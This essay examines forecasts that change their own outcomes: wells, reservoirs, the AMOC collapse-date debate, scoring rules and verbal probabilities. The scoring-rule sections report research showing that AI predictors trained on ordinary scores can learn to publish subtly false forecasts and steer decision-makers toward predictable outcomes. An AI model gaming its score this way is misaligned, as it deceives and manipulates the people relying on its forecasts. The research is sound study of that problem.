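Suppose the city also pumps water from an aquifer that holds 90 million cubic metres above the level at which the wells fail. People take out 15 million a year more than rain puts back, so if nothing changes, the wells will fail in 90/15 = 6 years. The hydrologist thinks the strongest cuts people would accept would reduce the yearly loss to 6 million, and the wells would then last 90/6 = 15 years.

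### Three meanings of "6 to 15 years"

The hydrologist could mean there is an 80% chance that the wells fail in that period. She could mean that they fail after 6 years if pumping continues and after 15 if the city cuts back hard. Or she may just think that any date in the range looks plausible, without saying how much a date outside it would surprise her.

In the second meaning, a range gives the lowest and highest of a set of conditional forecasts made under different scenarios, like the IPCC's 1.4 °C to 5.8 °C of warming. If the newspaper prints the range without the scenarios, readers may think the wells could last 15 years by luck, when they would last that long only if people pumped less.

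If the wells last 17 years, a hydrologist who had only the third meaning in mind can say that she never ruled that out.

### A range with a chance attached

"The wells will fail in 6 to 15 years" describes an event, so an 80% chance of it is an event probability. Publishing the forecast can change that probability, as with any other event probability.

Suppose the weather makes the date uncertain, with an 80% chance that the wells fail no more than two years before or after the calculated date. If the hydrologist expects readers not to respond, her private 80% range is 4 to 8 years. Suppose also that readers take the middle of a published range as the date, and cut back more the sooner it is. If they expect the wells to fail in *d* years, for any *d* from 6 to 15, they reduce the yearly loss to *d* million cubic metres, and the wells last about 90/*d* years. The middle of her range is 6,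 so publishing it leads to the strongest cuts. The wells then last about 15 years and almost certainly fail outside her 80% range.

She can fix this by choosing a range that accounts for how readers will react to it. If she publishes 7.5 to 11.5 years, readers expect 9.5, and 90/9.5 is also about 9.5, so the range keeps its 80% chance.

A sharp trigger causes the same trouble as before. Suppose the board orders the strongest cuts if the middle of the range is below 10 years and otherwise does nothing. No four-year range is correct, because the wells last about 15 years if its middle is below 10 and about 6 if it isn't. The hydrologist could publish 4 to 17 years. The middle is 10.5, so the board does nothing and the wells fail after about 6 years, which is inside the range. Her forecast would be right at least 80% of the time, but the years after 8 would serve only to stop the board from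 acting.

Forecasters can sometimes set a range without working out how people will react to the forecast. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, built 80% ranges for economic growth from the errors of past forecasts, including 1,307 German ones. A mid-September forecast of 2.1% growth for the current year has a range of about 1.75% to 2.45%, while a forecast of 1.7% for the next year has a range of −0.3% to 3.7%. In their tests, the ranges contained the actual figure about as often as they should. Because those past forecasts were published, their errors already include whatever effect publication usually has. This method needs many similar forecasts and a fairly stable reaction, so it is unlikely to work for the city's wells, which will probably fail only once.

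### How wide does the range have to be?

A range without a probability stays correct after publication if it contains every outcome that any reaction to it could produce. For the wells, the range of 6 to 15 years holds as long as the yearly loss stays between 6 and 15 million cubic metres. If farmers read the forecast and pump harder while they still can, the loss might rise to 18 million and the wells would fail in 5 years. If people cut back so much that rain replaces everything they pump, the wells never fail. A forecast that allows for both reactions can give only an earliest date, "not within 5 years".

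The same test applies to a range of probabilities. In the drought example, where *g*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, the chance of a shortage lies between 0.4 and 0.9 whatever number the hydrologist publishes. With the board's sharp trigger, the range must widen to 0.1 to 0.9. The wider range is correct, but a farmer would learn little from it.

The drought range can be narrower if readers always act on some number inside the range they have read. If the hydrologist publishes 0.4 to 0.9, the resulting chance must lie between 0.45 and 0.7. She could therefore publish 0.45 to 0.7 instead, which would put the chance between 0.55 and 0.675. Repeating this step narrows the range toward 0.6, the number that would have been correct if she had published it alone.

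She can't do this with the sharp trigger. If the range includes a number at or below 0.5, the board may act on that number and do nothing, so the range must include 0.9. But the board may act on 0.9 and ration, so the range must also include 0.1. Starting with a number above 0.5 gives the same result. A range can be true where no single probability is, but the more rationing lowers the chance, the less informative the range is. If rationing cut the chance only from 0.55 to 0.45, a range of 0.45 to 0.55 would be true and still useful.

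A narrower range also requires the forecaster to know more about her readers. For the wells, a forecast of "9 to 10 years" would still be correct after people read it, because 90/9 is 10 and 90/10 is 9, but only if they react to each date exactly as she supposes. For 6 to 15 years, she needs to know only the most and the least they might pump.

How much the extra width matters depends on the decision. If a new pipeline takes five years to build, a cautious city can see from "6 to 15 years" that it should start within a year. If the pipeline takes eight years, the city can't tell whether it has seven years to spare or is already too late.

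### Which date do readers act on?

A range leaves readers to choose a date for themselves. If they react to dates as before, their choice determines when the wells fail.

| Date readers act on | Yearly loss (million cubic metres) | Wells fail after |
|---|---|---|
| Early end, 6 years | 6 | 15 years |
| Midpoint, 10.5 years | 10.5 | About 8.6 years |
| Late end, 15 years | 15 | 6 years |

The wells fail within the published range in every row, but if a city prepares for one end of the range, they fail at the other. A cautious city whose wells last 15 years may decide that the hydrologist exaggerated and ignore her next warning. Planning for the midpoint of 10.5 years is no safer, because the wells would then fail almost two years early. The hydrologist also never said that 10.5 years was the most likely date.

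### A set of probabilities

Someone who gives a range without a probability may still mean something exact. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley represented beliefs by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. He interpreted the set's lower and upper probabilities as betting prices. For a bet that pays 1 if the wells fail within ten years, the lower probability is the most a person would pay to buy the bet, and the upper probability is the least she would accept to sell it. At prices in between, she may neither buy nor sell. "6 to 15 years" could then mean that every probability distribution she takes seriously gives those years at least an 80% chance.

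The philosopher Adam Elga objected in 2010 that such a person may turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose the hydrologist's set of probabilities for a shortage runs from 0.1 to 0.9. One bet wins her 15 if there is a shortage and loses her 10 if there isn't, and a second bet does the reverse. She may refuse both, because she would expect to lose 7.5 on the first if the chance of a shortage were 0.1, and 7.5 on the second if it were 0.9. But taking both would win her 5 whether or not there was a shortage. Defenders reply that if she knows both bets are coming, she should judge them as a pair. Whether she accepts the second bet may then depend on whether she took the first, even though the first bet doesn't affect what the second one pays.

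A very wide set of probabilities may also fail to narrow as evidence comes in. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the wells are failing as if they are not raises a probability of 1% to about 9%, but it also raises 0.1% to about 1%, which replaces the 1% that moved up. A set containing every probability between 0 and 1 therefore still contains all of them afterwards. Walley recognised this and used narrower starting sets, but someone then has to justify their endpoints, which may be no easier than justifying a single probability.

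Learning can even widen a set of probabilities, which critics find particularly strange. The hydrologist tosses a fair coin without looking, and a perfectly reliable informant tells her that it landed heads if and only if a shortage is coming. Her probability of heads was 0.5, and now it is anything from 0.1 to 0.9. This seems less strange given that heads would now mean a shortage, and she knew very little about whether one was coming.

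A 2026 forum post, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, defends ranges on different grounds. It uses the economist Charles Manski's idea of partial identification, in which data can confine a quantity to a region but not to a single point. Its main example is catastrophe from AI. Two models may imply completely different levels of danger but both predict no catastrophe so far, so the absence of one doesn't favour either model. The post claims that even a thousand years without catastrophe wouldn't help decide between them. That is true only if the more alarming model also predicts a thousand years without catastrophe. If it gave a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, that outcome would be about 23,000 times as likely under a model with no danger.

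### Dating the collapse of an ocean current

A forecaster may also give a range because her model is weak. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south, and helps keep western Europe mild. In July 2023, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* that the AMOC would reach a tipping point around 2057, with a 95% confidence interval of 2025 to 2095.

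Continuous measurements of the AMOC began only in 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea-surface temperatures from part of the North Atlantic between 1870 and 2020. They subtracted twice the global average change to remove the effect of general warming. They then measured the size of the fluctuations and how long each took to die away, which both increase as a system becomes less stable. Both had risen beyond their normal range since about 1970.

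To turn these signs into a date, they used the equation

d*X* = −(*A*(*X* − *m*)² + *λ*) d*t* + *σ* d*B*

where *X* is the temperature record that stands in for the AMOC, *λ* is the pressure on it, *σ* d*B* adds random disturbances, and *A* and *m* are constants. While *λ* is negative, the current has a stable state. When *λ* reaches zero, this state disappears and the current collapses. The Ditlevsens assumed that *λ* had risen in a straight line since 1924. One of their methods estimated *λ* from the growing fluctuations and extended the line to zero. Their preferred method found the values that made the whole record most likely. For the confidence interval, they simulated 1,000 records from the fitted model and estimated a tipping date from each.

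Newspapers emphasized the early end of the range. In *The climate scientist's dilemma* (Harmsen, 2023), Peter Ditlevsen, who had spoken with his sister Susanne to more than 70 journalists, says "We are actually a bit sad about 2025". The risk of tipping that early was extremely small even by the Ditlevsens' own figures. They also thought that 2057 gave a false impression of precision. Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* presented the interval as hard limits, describing a collapse "as early as 2025 and no later than 2095". A few weeks of headlines are very unlikely to have changed the date of a collapse, but the coverage suggests which parts of a range readers remember.

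Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024) reported in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* that their code had partly used the previous observation where it needed the current one. Fixing this moved the central estimate to 2065 and the interval to 2037–2109, so the range now starts later. The journal published an *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025) the following August.

### Are the dates too uncertain to give?

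Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, had a more basic objection. They questioned the model, the use of one temperature record to represent a whole ocean circulation, and the quality of the older data. Early measurements were sparse, and the methods used to fill the gaps can make fluctuations look smaller than they were, so better coverage later can look like growing instability.

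One test of the model applied three dating methods to 10,000 artificial records from a system that can't tip. The Ditlevsens' preferred method gave a tipping date every time. A method based on how long fluctuations last did so about three quarters of the time, and one that allows for changing disturbances did so about half the time. The methods assume that a tipping point lies ahead, so they can produce a date even when there isn't one.

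In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Ditlevsens' record. They replaced the squared term in the equation with a cubic expression, which allows either a collapse or a smooth decline. The cubic model fitted the record at least as well and predicted no collapse. They then applied the Ditlevsens' method to records simulated from this fitted model, and it typically dated a collapse to the middle of this century.

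They also found that the 95% intervals could be much too narrow even if the original equation was right. In simulations with a true tipping date of 2174, about 15% of the intervals ended by 2109. The procedure seemed to do better when the true date was close to the Ditlevsens' estimate, but nobody knows the true date. Much of the narrowness came from a penalty in the calculation that discouraged small values of *A*. Choices like this can greatly change the interval calculated from the same record.

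| Analysis | Central date | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, preprint of April 2023 | 2057 | 2034–2128 |
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, corrected article | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| The same, subtracting global warming once instead of twice | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Morr and colleagues, penalty removed and code improved | Not given | 2042–5108 |
| Morr and colleagues, Bayesian version | 2122 | 2055–2512 |

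The last row is the only one that gives a probability for the date, but only if one accepts the model and its starting assumptions. Even a range with a percentage beside it may not be a probability forecast. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions, but any particular interval may have a very different chance of containing it. For example, a procedure could ignore the data and answer "some time after today" nineteen times in twenty and "before 1900" the other time. It would be right about a future collapse 95% of the time, even though the answer "before 1900" would have no chance of being right.

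All of these criticisms would apply even if nobody had read the forecast, so they concern deep uncertainty and not reflexivity.

The Ditlevsens' forecast leaves out human reactions because it assumes that the pressure on the AMOC will keep growing in a straight line. Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that the warming effect of carbon dioxide would keep rising that way only in an extreme scenario where fossil fuel use grows rapidly. The Ditlevsens called for fast emissions cuts to avoid the collapse, so their dates are better read as a warning than as a prediction.

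### Later estimates

None of the critics claims the AMOC is safe. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse in a complex climate model and found a warning sign in how the AMOC carries fresh water across the southern edge of the Atlantic. They concluded that the real current is heading towards tipping, but their warning sign doesn't indicate when it would tip.

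*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) gives a 10–90% range of 2037 to 2064 for the collapse, and a 59% chance, plus or minus 17 percentage points, that it happens before 2050. The paper uses the same climate model to find where measurements best predict the date, and applies the result to reconstructions of the real ocean. This method avoids the Ditlevsens' simple equation but assumes that the real Atlantic behaves like one model.

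Other models' results are much less alarming. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* (June 2026) notes that the IPCC's latest assessment found no abrupt collapse this century in any of the newest generation of climate models, though the panel was less confident about this than before. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) finds evidence of an approaching tipping point but says the chance of a collapse before 2100 is still debated. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) raises the question of what would count as a crossing, since some simulated collapses may be temporary responses rather than lasting shifts to a different state.

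Forecasters might get further by agreeing on an earlier event to watch for, as the forum post on catastrophes also recommends. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) describe a candidate in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*. In their detailed ocean simulation, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a slower northward drift since 1993. An actual jump would be easy to see and would give governments a reason to act before a collapse, but the lead time of a few decades comes from only one simulated collapse, so nobody can say how reliable it is.

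## Can forecasters be scored when their forecasts change the outcome?

A government deciding which forecasters to believe about the Atlantic, or about its own reservoirs, would want to know how well they have done before. But the proper scoring rules that statisticians use to measure this are guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

### Why the Brier score normally rewards honesty

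The best-known rule comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It charges a penalty of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the published probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the hydrologist publishes 30% and the reservoir runs low, her penalty is 0.7² = 0.49. If it stays full enough, her penalty is 0.3² = 0.09.

Suppose the chance of a shortage is *q* and publication doesn't change it. Her expected penalty is then

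*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term is the variance of the outcome, which is largest when the chance is 50% and the event is hardest to predict. She can't change it, so she minimizes her expected penalty by publishing *p* = *q*, which makes the first term zero. If she believes the chance is 30%, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for publishing 30% and 0.25 for publishing 50%.

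### Steering towards a predictable outcome

In the drought example, publishing *p* makes the chance of a shortage *g*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, and the correct forecast is 0.6. With *g*(*p*) in place of *q*, the expected penalty becomes

2*p*² − 2.3*p* + 0.9

which is lowest at *p* = 2.3/4 = 0.575. If the hydrologist publishes 57.5%, people save a little less water than they would at 60%, and the chance of a shortage rises to 61.25%. Her error of 3.75 points adds about 0.0014 to her penalty. But a 61.25% chance is further from 50% than a 60% chance, so the outcome is easier to predict, which takes off about 0.0027. She gains by understating the risk and making a shortage more likely.

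The gain is tiny here, but it can be large when people follow the forecast instead of resisting it. With the reaction *g*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, the only correct forecast is 0.5. The expected Brier penalty is 0.1 + 0.6*p* − 0.6*p*², which is highest at 0.5, so the correct forecast gets the worst expected score. If she publishes either 0 or 1 instead, her expected penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.1, even though publishing 0 leads to a 10% chance of a shortage and publishing 1 leads to a 90% chance.

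Other proper scoring rules have the same weakness. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every strictly proper rule, the outcome can react to forecasts in such a way that the only correct forecast scores worse than an incorrect one. They also show that, for smooth reactions drawn at random and under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct unless it is at the edge of the scale. Their main concern is AI systems trained to predict. Training might push such a system towards even tiny improvements in score, whereas a human hydrologist would hardly change her forecast to reduce her penalty by about 0.001.

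### Can a better rule remove the incentive?

For an event that either happens or doesn't, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a scoring rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to correct as anyone requires, though not exactly correct. They assume a known limit on how fast the event's chance changes as the published probability changes. Under their rule, the penalty for a small error grows exponentially with the probability. At every probability, this penalty outweighs nearly everything the forecaster could gain by shifting the outcome.

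In the drought example, such a rule could lead the hydrologist to publish 59.3%, which would make the chance 60.3%. But keeping her error to one point would require a penalty for small errors that is about 4,000 times as large near two thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one part of the scale and a few cents in another. They prove that any rule with the same guarantee has similarly uneven stakes, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The guarantee also doesn't cover the water board's trigger at 0.5, because the chance jumps by 80 points there.

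With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the error stays below a certain size, which depends on how much the forecaster can influence the outcome. As her influence becomes very small, that size shrinks no faster than in proportion to it.

This matters for thresholds because a date has more than two possible values. The positive result applies to "Will the wells fail by 2032?" because it is a yes-or-no question. The guarantee no longer holds if a forecaster gives a full set of probabilities for the date, such as the chances that the wells fail by 2032, between 2032 and 2040, or later.

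Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated how large the errors could be under a rule equivalent to the Brier score. In one of their yes-or-no settings, the event's chance moves towards the forecast by half as much as the forecast moves, and the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by up to 25 percentage points. For example, if the correct forecast is 49%, the forecaster scores best by publishing 0%, which lowers the event's chance to 24.5%. For events with five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random reactions and got results for 948. The average error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, was 0.10, equivalent to wrongly moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. All these reactions were linear and invented, so the errors show how far the incentive could distort forecasts, not how often real forecasters act on it.

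### Lying about the option nobody takes

Conditional forecasts let the hydrologist give a correct answer, which the board's trigger had made impossible, but they don't ensure that honesty earns her the best score. Boeken and colleagues show this with a two-action example adapted from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm (2010). In a reservoir version of their example, the board wants the reservoir full by spring. The true chance is 50% if it repairs leaks and 25% if it bans hosepipes, and the board chooses whichever option has the higher chance in her published forecast.

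If the hydrologist reports both numbers honestly, the board repairs leaks and her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she publishes 20% for repairs and an honest 25% for the ban, the board bans hosepipes, which halves the chance of a full reservoir compared with repairs but lowers her expected penalty to about 0.19. Her forecast for the ban is correct, and nobody can test the 20% because the board never repairs the leaks.

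Their second theorem shows more generally that no ordinary scoring rule that meaningfully separates better forecasts from worse ones rewards correct forecasts for every way the board might react. This holds even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the board's action. To prove it, they imagine one action whose outcome is hard to predict and another whose outcome is easy to predict. The board takes the second action only if the forecaster publishes a particular, slightly false number for its outcome. She then gets a better score by being slightly wrong about the easy outcome than by being right about the hard one.

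Real boards are unlikely to behave so perversely. But the proof shows that whoever sets the rule must either know something about how the board decides or use more information than one forecast and one outcome.

### What could replace an ordinary score?

The board could pay the hydrologist according to how good the outcome is for the board, a kind of payment Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied in 2020. If she earns 1 when the reservoir is full and nothing otherwise, she earns 0.5 on average with an honest forecast and 0.25 with the lie. But she would earn just as much as with the honest forecast by publishing 90% for repairs, because the board would still choose them. Boeken and colleagues add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action worth recommending. If the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − Brier penalty), she can expect 0.65 with the honest forecast, about 0.62 with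 the 90% forecast and about 0.41 with the lie.

This works only if the board always chooses the action that looks best in the forecast and can put a value on every outcome. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often find such values hard to specify, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what they value.

Another remedy uses repeated outcomes to remove the reward for steering. The Brier penalty consists of the squared error plus the variance, and the forecaster gains from steering only by lowering the variance. Boeken and colleagues therefore estimate the squared error alone, which they call a divergence. Suppose the forecaster publishes *p* for *n* comparable cases under the same condition, and the event happens in a share *s* of them. Her penalty is

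(*s* − *p*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)

If she publishes 60% for ten reservoirs and seven run low, this comes to 0.01 − 0.023 = −0.013. A single result can be negative by luck, but the average over many repetitions equals the true squared error. In the drought example, her expected penalty would now be lowest at exactly 0.6. The method needs at least two outcomes for every condition, so it can't be used for a single set of wells that fails once.

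Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that decision-makers randomise. Suppose the board takes the better-looking action with a 90% chance and the other with a 10% chance, and divides the hydrologist's penalty by the chance of the action it took. Both actions then count equally in her expected penalty, however rarely the board takes one of them. Her expected penalty is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44 if she is honest and 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53 if she publishes 20% for repairs. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to choosing a terrible action at random and may not know the exact chance they give each action. If they make the chance of a terrible action very small, they also have to multiply the penalty by a very large number when they take it.

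Hudson proposes making forecasters compete by scoring each one on her own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so that the scores add up to zero. Steering the board towards a predictable outcome then helps her rivals as much as it helps her. Suppose two hydrologists both publish 20% for repairs, and the board believes the more favourable forecast for each action. Either could switch to the honest 50%, get the board to repair the leaks and beat her rival by 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09, so they won't both keep publishing the false 20%.

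Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true chances, then in every equilibrium the board takes its best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among rules that treat all forecasters, actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules have this property. Hudson also trained small models to make predictions in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained on an ordinary score learned to steer the decision-maker and became less accurate across all the actions, while competing models kept improving. Two real hydrologists seldom have the same information, and Hudson has not yet extended the proof to that case. In the experiments, though, competing models still did well when their predictions differed.

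Competition, payment by results and randomising each need only one outcome, so all three remain possible for a threshold that people cross only once. But no government would agree to randomise if one of the actions might cause the disaster it is trying to avoid. Competition and payment by results assume that the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision-maker, which is false if households respond to it too. Both methods encourage forecasters to be honest in advance, but the score after a single crossing is mostly luck and is weak evidence of which forecaster was better.

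### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction*, a machine-learning paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), provides terms for the two competing answers in the drought example. The fixed point, 0.6, is performatively stable, which means that no other prediction would score better on the outcomes that 0.6 brings about. The prediction 0.575 is performatively optimal, which means that it has the lowest expected penalty after accounting for its own effect on the outcomes.

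They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias moves towards the forecast. In one example, the chance of heads is 0.65 + 0.1*p*, where *p* is the forecast probability of heads. The stable forecast is about 72.2%, but the optimal forecast is 75%, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. Exaggerating improves the forecaster's expected score here because it makes the coin more predictable.

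Perdomo and colleagues also show that repeatedly retraining a model on the results of its own predictions leads to a stable model if outcomes react weakly enough and the penalty has a suitable shape. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal predictions lie close together. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart in other cases, and develop ways to find the optimal one directly. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

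Whether to aim for the stable forecast or the one with the lowest penalty depends on what the penalty measures. A bank whose penalty is the money it loses on bad loans has good reason to minimise it, including by influencing borrowers through its predictions. But if the penalty measures accuracy, a forecaster who minimises it may have to publish a number she knows is wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore use stability as the standard for an honest forecast. They find that a prediction market in which each trader has little weight ends up near a stable forecast, because no trader gains much by trying to change the outcome.

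Even an honest forecast may do harm. In one example, a newspaper predicts a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be stable. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the newspaper's expected score would be just as good if it published 90% and helped to cause the run.

Good calibration is weak evidence of skill for the same reason. Suppose two hydrologists each advise 100 towns where farmers hoard water as in the earlier example, so that either 10% or 90% would be correct if published. One hydrologist publishes 10% everywhere and sees about ten shortages, while the other publishes 90% and sees about ninety. Both are well calibrated, but the second caused about eighty extra shortages. To detect this, someone would have to compare the second hydrologist's towns with similar towns that received a different forecast.

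Lenders can make this mistake with their own data. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When such borrowers default, the bank may conclude that it judged them correctly.

### Scoring a range of dates

A range with a stated chance has a proper scoring rule of its own, the interval score, which Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery set out in 2007. For a range from *l* to *u* and an actual date *x*, the penalty is

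(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (the distance from *x* to the nearer end, if *x* is outside the range)

where *α* is the stated chance of falling outside. For an 80% range, *α* is 0.2 and 2/*α* is 10. If the hydrologist gives 6 to 15 years and the wells fail after 10, her penalty is the width, 9. If they fail after 17 years, it is 9 + 10 × 2 = 29.

Extending the late end of the range by a year adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 10 if the wells fail after the extended range. The extension improves the expected score as long as the chance of a later failure is above 10%. The same holds at the early end, so a forecaster whose range doesn't affect when the wells fail gets the best expected score by leaving a 10% chance of failure on each side of the range.

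The rule works only if the forecaster states the probability that her range will contain the outcome. If the hydrologist says only "6 to 15 years" and the wells last 17 years, her penalty would be 17 if she meant a 50% range and 89 if she meant a 95% range. If people never cross the threshold, the penalty would grow without limit, so she would need to give a separate probability that the wells fail at all, or agree on a final date for scoring.

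Forecasters who give date ranges can also improve their scores by steering the outcome. Suppose farmers who expect the wells to fail soon race to pump before their neighbours do. A forecast of 5 to 7 years and one of 11 to 19 years might then each be correct if published, with the later range wider because the weather has more time to change the failure date. If the spread of possible dates is proportional to the width of the range, the expected penalty for the later range is four times as large, so a hydrologist who cared only about her score would publish the earlier one.

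### Scoring a range of probabilities

Scoring "a 45% to 70% chance" is difficult even when nobody reacts to it. Adding the Brier penalties for both ends would never reward the hydrologist for reporting a range. Whichever probability in her range we use to calculate the expected penalty, she would minimize it by setting both ends equal to that probability. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, strictly proper rule that produces a single number as its score can elicit a lower and an upper probability.

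Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace such failures to the forecaster's indecision. One report may look better if the chance is 45% and another if it is 70%, so she can't rank them. They suggest the decision-maker tell her how he will turn the range into a decision, for example by averaging or by assuming the worst. She can then rank her reports by the same method. But if she knows he will use only the midpoint, she has no reason to report the right width, so they have him choose one of several methods at random and tell her only the probability of each. This works only if she is willing to judge her payment by his methods.

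In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues instead use ordinary scoring rules and ask which single forecasts a person with a set of probabilities would accept. If she accepts any forecast that is best under at least one probability in her set, the forecasts she accepts match the set exactly. If she instead minimizes her worst expected penalty under the Brier score, she reports 50% whenever it lies in her range. People with ranges of 45% to 70% and 10% to 90% would both report 50%, so a reader couldn't tell who knew more. Even in the first case, paying her for one forecast seems to give her no reason to reveal the others she would have accepted.

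### Scoring a condition that never happens

A conditional forecast avoids this difficulty with ranges if it gives one probability for each condition. The board can apply the Brier score to whichever condition occurs and ignore the rest, much as decision markets refund bets on the option not taken. This is why the hydrologist was not penalized for her 20% for repairing leaks. Boeken and colleagues show that if the board always takes the action that looks best in the forecast, no proper scoring rule can strictly reward honest forecasts for the other actions.

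Hudson's competition limits how large such lies can be. Suppose a hosepipe ban has a 40% chance of filling the reservoir, repairs have a 50% chance, and one hydrologist publishes only 5% for the ban. Her rival could publish 51% for it, and the board would then ban hosepipes. The rival would be wrong by 11 points and the first hydrologist by 35, so the rival would win. If the first hydrologist's false number were within 10 points of the truth, the rival could not win this way, because she would have to exaggerate by more than 10 points to get the board to switch.

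A board that won't randomise or hire a rival can still test the hydrologist's method on past droughts. If other boards left withdrawals unchanged during some of those droughts, she can calculate the chance of a shortage using only what people knew at the time, and the board can compare her answers with what happened. Her forecasts can't have influenced those outcomes because nobody had seen them. The comparison is unfair, though, if those boards left withdrawals unchanged because they already expected rain.

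## What do decision-makers lose when probabilities are left out?

A forecaster who never gives a probability can't get a bad Brier score, but her readers still have to decide what to do. How much they lose without a probability depends on how they would have used it.

### One decision, several forecasts

In the reservoir example, the chance of a shortage is 90% if the water board doesn't ration and 10% if it does. Suppose rationing causes the city a loss of 10 and a shortage causes a loss of 50. The expected loss is 0.9 × 50 = 45 without rationing and 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 15 with it. Rationing is worthwhile because it reduces the expected loss from a shortage by 0.8 × 50 = 40, which is more than the 10 it adds.

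The board can't get this answer from a single published probability. Suppose the hydrologist is 90% sure that the board will ration. Her overall forecast of a shortage is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. A board member who multiplies 18% by 50 gets an expected loss of 9 and may think it isn't worth spending 10 to avoid it. But the figure is low only because the hydrologist expected the board to ration. If the board votes against rationing, the chance of a shortage rises to 90%.

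A published probability of 50% would be no better. It could describe a reservoir where the outcome depends entirely on rationing and the board is equally likely to approve or reject it, or one where the chance is 50% whatever the board does.

Suppose a water board is voting on rationing and is told, "The reservoir will fall below 20% between June 2028 and October 2030." The board can't tell from this forecast how rationing would change the date. Even separate ranges with and without rationing might not be enough. If the hydrologist forecasts 2028 to 2030 without rationing and 2029 to 2034 with it, rationing might delay the shortage by several years or hardly at all.

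She could also state the condition without numbers and say that rationing would greatly reduce the risk. That is true whether rationing cuts the chance from 90% to 10% or from 15% to 1%, but in the second case it removes only 7 of expected loss and isn't worth 10.

The board needs to know whether rationing lowers the chance of a shortage by more than 10/50, or 20 percentage points. It can work this out from rough estimates of the chance with and without rationing. If the chance is between 70% and 95% without rationing and between 5% and 40% with it, the reduction is at least 30 points and the board should ration. In *One without the Other?*, Gleditsch argues that anyone who recommends a policy is predicting its consequences. A board that votes without the two estimates is still acting on some view of the difference between them.

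### What readers take "likely" to mean

Many experts offer a phrase instead of a probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, told a conference in June 2026 that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He thinks such phrases protect experts from being wrong. High-status experts have little reason to give numbers, because they can at best tie with everyone else and could lose standing.

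The phrase would be useless to the water board. If rationing leaves a 10% risk, it is worth its cost only when the risk without it is above 30%. At 20%, rationing saves 5, which is less than it costs, and at 80% it saves 35, which is more. The expert could later claim to have meant either 20% or 80%. Tetlock's account explains why vagueness suits experts, though some may avoid numbers because they sincerely doubt they can give any.

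*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts how a vague phrase misled President Kennedy about the Bay of Pigs invasion. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but their report to Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote it thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and approved the invasion.

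To prevent this, official scales assign a range of probabilities to each word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the US intelligence agencies' scale on 924 members of the public. Participants read sentences from real intelligence reports and gave the lowest, highest and best estimate of what the writer meant. Agreement with the official meaning averaged 32% when they saw only the words, and 66% when the sentence had the official range in brackets. A link to the full scale, or a box that appeared when they moved the mouse over the word, made little difference. In an earlier experiment by David Budescu and colleagues, with sentences from IPCC reports, readers clicked on such a link only one time in eight.

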